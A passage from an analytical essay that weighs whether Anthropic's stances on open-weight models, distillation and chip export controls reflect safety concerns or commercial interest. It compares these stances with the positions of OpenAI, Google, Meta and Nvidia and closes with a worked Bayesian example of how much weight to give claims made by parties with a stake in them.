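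Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, joined the criticism in April 2026, accusing Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over its decision to restrict Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*, 2026). In November dozens of researchers and company founders signed an open letter accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Ma covered the letter prominently in the Global Times, which has its own interest in the success of Chinese models.

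Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that California's Senate Bill 53, which the company had supported, spares smaller developers. This reply works better for start-ups that buy models than for those that build competing ones. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, he also denied ever having wanted protection from competition.

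Nobody can check a denial like that directly. But a company's conduct offers some evidence, especially whether it held the position before it had much money at stake, whether the position goes against its interests in any way, and whether its view changed when the market changed.

### Anthropic's record

Amodei was worried about published weights before Anthropic existed. He was a senior researcher at OpenAI in 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 even though it had no product to protect. By the time he warned the Senate about open release in 2023, Anthropic was selling access to Claude, but its revenue that year was less than it now earns in a day. In the same testimony he asked for tighter control of the supply chain for AI chips, long before Anthropic was losing customers to Chinese open-weight models.

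Anthropic's campaign against distillation is newer. The company published its detailed accusations in February 2026, after finding competitors collecting Claude's answers on a large scale. It may have had nothing to report before then, but it took this position when its business was being harmed.

Some of Anthropic's positions have cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. It also refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that only wanted favours from Washington would probably have avoided that dispute, although it had nothing to do with open weights.

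Anthropic's support for state regulation is more relevant. Axios compares two versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI. Anthropic supported the one with stricter rules for developers, including itself. That version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI supported a version without these provisions.

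Salop and Scheffman argue that a company can gain from a rule that costs its competitors more, which is a reason not to treat this as proof of sincerity. But a Massachusetts law would mostly bind Anthropic's large American competitors, which can afford the tests about as easily as Anthropic can. The state has little power over Moonshot. As Zhou notes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. If Anthropic's main aim were to hold back Chinese open-weight models, a strict state law would be a poor way to do it.

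Other conduct fits a safety motive less well. *Anthropic招股书曝光* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing for safety work during one sample week in July 2026. One week is a small sample, and some important safety work needs little computing, but the share is modest for a company that warns of catastrophe. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its own development unless the rest of the industry does too. The company also dropped its promise to pause alone just as competition was becoming fiercer.

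On open weights, though, Amodei's position changed in the opposite direction from what a simple theory of regulatory capture would predict. In 2023, when open-weight models were a minor commercial threat, he suggested special obligations for large companies that publish their models. By July 2026 the threat was serious, and he asked for the same tests for everyone, with the results to show whether open models were more dangerous. Political pressure could explain part of the change, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had reason to avoid looking like the only company that wanted open weights banned.

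Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to put safety before profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and trustees with no financial stake generally choose a majority of its directors. The law therefore allows Anthropic to choose a less profitable position but doesn't require it to.

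### A ban, chips and distillation

Officials in Washington were considering a rule that would have barred American companies from using Chinese models. This would have helped Anthropic directly, because Amazon could not have offered Kimi K3 to the same customers who buy Claude. Amodei publicly rejected the idea, which is evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants the government to eliminate its open-weight competitors.

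Amodei's opposition to a ban on open-weight models isn't very strong evidence that Anthropic is setting aside its commercial interests, because supporting a ban would have hurt its business. Anthropic depends on cloud companies that also sell open models, and much of the industry had just signed a letter against restrictions. A company in that position might oppose an unpopular ban and support less conspicuous measures that hurt the same competitors. Two of the three measures Amodei proposed instead, on chips and distillation, would hurt those competitors.

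The case for limits on chips follows closely from what Amodei says he fears most, an authoritarian government with stronger AI than the United States. He argues in his post for Anthropic that China can't make enough advanced chips, so it can't overtake American developers without buying American ones. The limits would apply equally to a model that the Chinese army kept secret. They would also slow Anthropic's competitors and might leave more chips for American buyers. Security and commercial motives lead to the same policy, so his support for it is weak evidence of which matters more to him. He asked for chip controls as early as 2023, which counts in his favour.

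Distillation is harder to separate from Anthropic's business. Amodei presents it as a way for China to get around the limits on chips and come within a few months of the best American models. But it also lets competitors offer similar abilities at a lower price, as Anthropic tells its investors. Stopping it would cost the company some revenue. Customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. Losing that income would still be worthwhile for Anthropic if stopping distillation kept cheaper competitors several months further behind.

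The details of a distillation rule would show more clearly who gains than general support for one would. A narrow rule would punish companies that open thousands of accounts under false names. Under a broad rule, any resemblance to Claude might count as suspicious, and Axios reports that supporters of open models warn this could restrict even independently developed models. The broad version would protect Anthropic's sales much more than safety. In his post, Amodei endorsed the open letter's call for targeted rules, so he has at least committed to the narrower approach.

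Anthropic has also done a little to help open-weight developers. Its researchers worked with AE Studio on the method for confining dangerous knowledge to removable modules and published the results. A company that only wanted to keep open models off the market would have little reason to do that, but this is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives because the work was preliminary and probably cheap by its standards.

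A company with several sincere concerns will find it easier to press for the remedies that also help its sales, even if nobody inside it is dishonest. It is much more plausible that this happened at Anthropic than that the company invented its safety concerns to protect its business, a stronger charge that doesn't fit this history.

### The letter's signatories

The companies that signed the open letter have interests at least as clear as Anthropic's, and they took on fewer obligations. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to test a model, delay a release or monitor its customers. Nvidia and the cloud companies had a commercial interest before they took up the cause, because they already sold chips and computing. Publishing its own models costs Nvidia money, but those models also create demand for its chips.

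OpenAI's position has changed with the market. In 2024 it argued that open-weight developers might be unable to rely on safeguards around a model. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 shook the industry, Altman wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The company tested gpt-oss carefully before publishing it about six months later, so competition may have made OpenAI more willing to publish without changing its view of the danger.

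In 2024 Google favoured a strong presumption against publishing the weights of some future models, but two years later it signed a letter warning against premature restrictions. The positions are compatible because Google had also urged caution about government limits, but the letter omits the presumption, which would constrain Google. Axios observed that by signing, Google and OpenAI left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on.

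Meta has changed its position the most. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta could afford to publish its models because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. By 2026 Meta was selling access to closed models, keeping its best one private and requiring large companies to make a separate agreement before using Muse Spark Open. Its support for open models weakened as it found a way to earn money from hosting.

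Sacks has a financial interest too. He co-founded a venture capital firm, and investors in start-ups generally benefit from cheap models and light regulation. If such an interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit his as well as Anthropic's.

Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. The letter's signatories conceded that developers can't control published weights, a point that helps their opponents. Researchers at Z.AI similarly supported more cautious thresholds for models like their own. Nvidia and Anthropic both opposed a blanket ban, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. Because the two companies have opposing business interests, their agreement is better evidence than either company's opinion alone.

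### When motive matters

An argument can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Closed-model developers gain if people believe that anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, but independent researchers have done it many times and published their methods, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it. Similarly, Hugging Face's experience during the attack on its servers supports the letter's claim that defenders need open models, regardless of what Nvidia earns from chips.

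Altman's remark about Mythos illustrates why a company's motive for making a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Restricting a model because it is too dangerous for the public is excellent publicity, and Anthropic may well have known that. But Mozilla then fixed hundreds of security flaws with the model's help, so the ability was real, whatever Anthropic's reasons for talking about it.

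A company's motives matter much more when only that company can see the evidence for its claims. Only Anthropic has complete records of who used Claude, how many accounts it banned and what the banned users were trying to do. Outsiders can't repeat its count of the exchanges that Alibaba or Moonshot collected, so they have to decide how far to believe it, and a company's interest in the answer should affect that decision.

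A small calculation shows by how much. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a competitor's model is dangerous, and a company with private evidence then reports that it is. The company would report a real danger 90 per cent of the time. If it has nothing to gain, it would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and the regulator should now put the chance of danger at:

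(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79 per cent

If the company stands to gain and would raise a false alarm 60 per cent of the time, the same report should raise the regulator's estimate to only 39 per cent. The report is still evidence, but it is far too weak to justify keeping a model off the market.

The same caution applies to evidence that favours open weights. A cloud company that hosts Kimi K3 can find out how often its customers misuse the model, but it has a commercial reason not to look closely or publish what it finds. An open-weight developer that tests its own model in private has an interest in a reassuring result.

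Regulators who can see the evidence themselves don't have to guess whether a company is sincere. They could require a company that reports large-scale distillation to show the account records to an independent examiner bound by confidentiality. They could also let government testers examine both a company's own hosted models and the open-weight models it warns about. A company that had exaggerated would have more reason to resist such an inspection than one with sound evidence, which would lose little from it.
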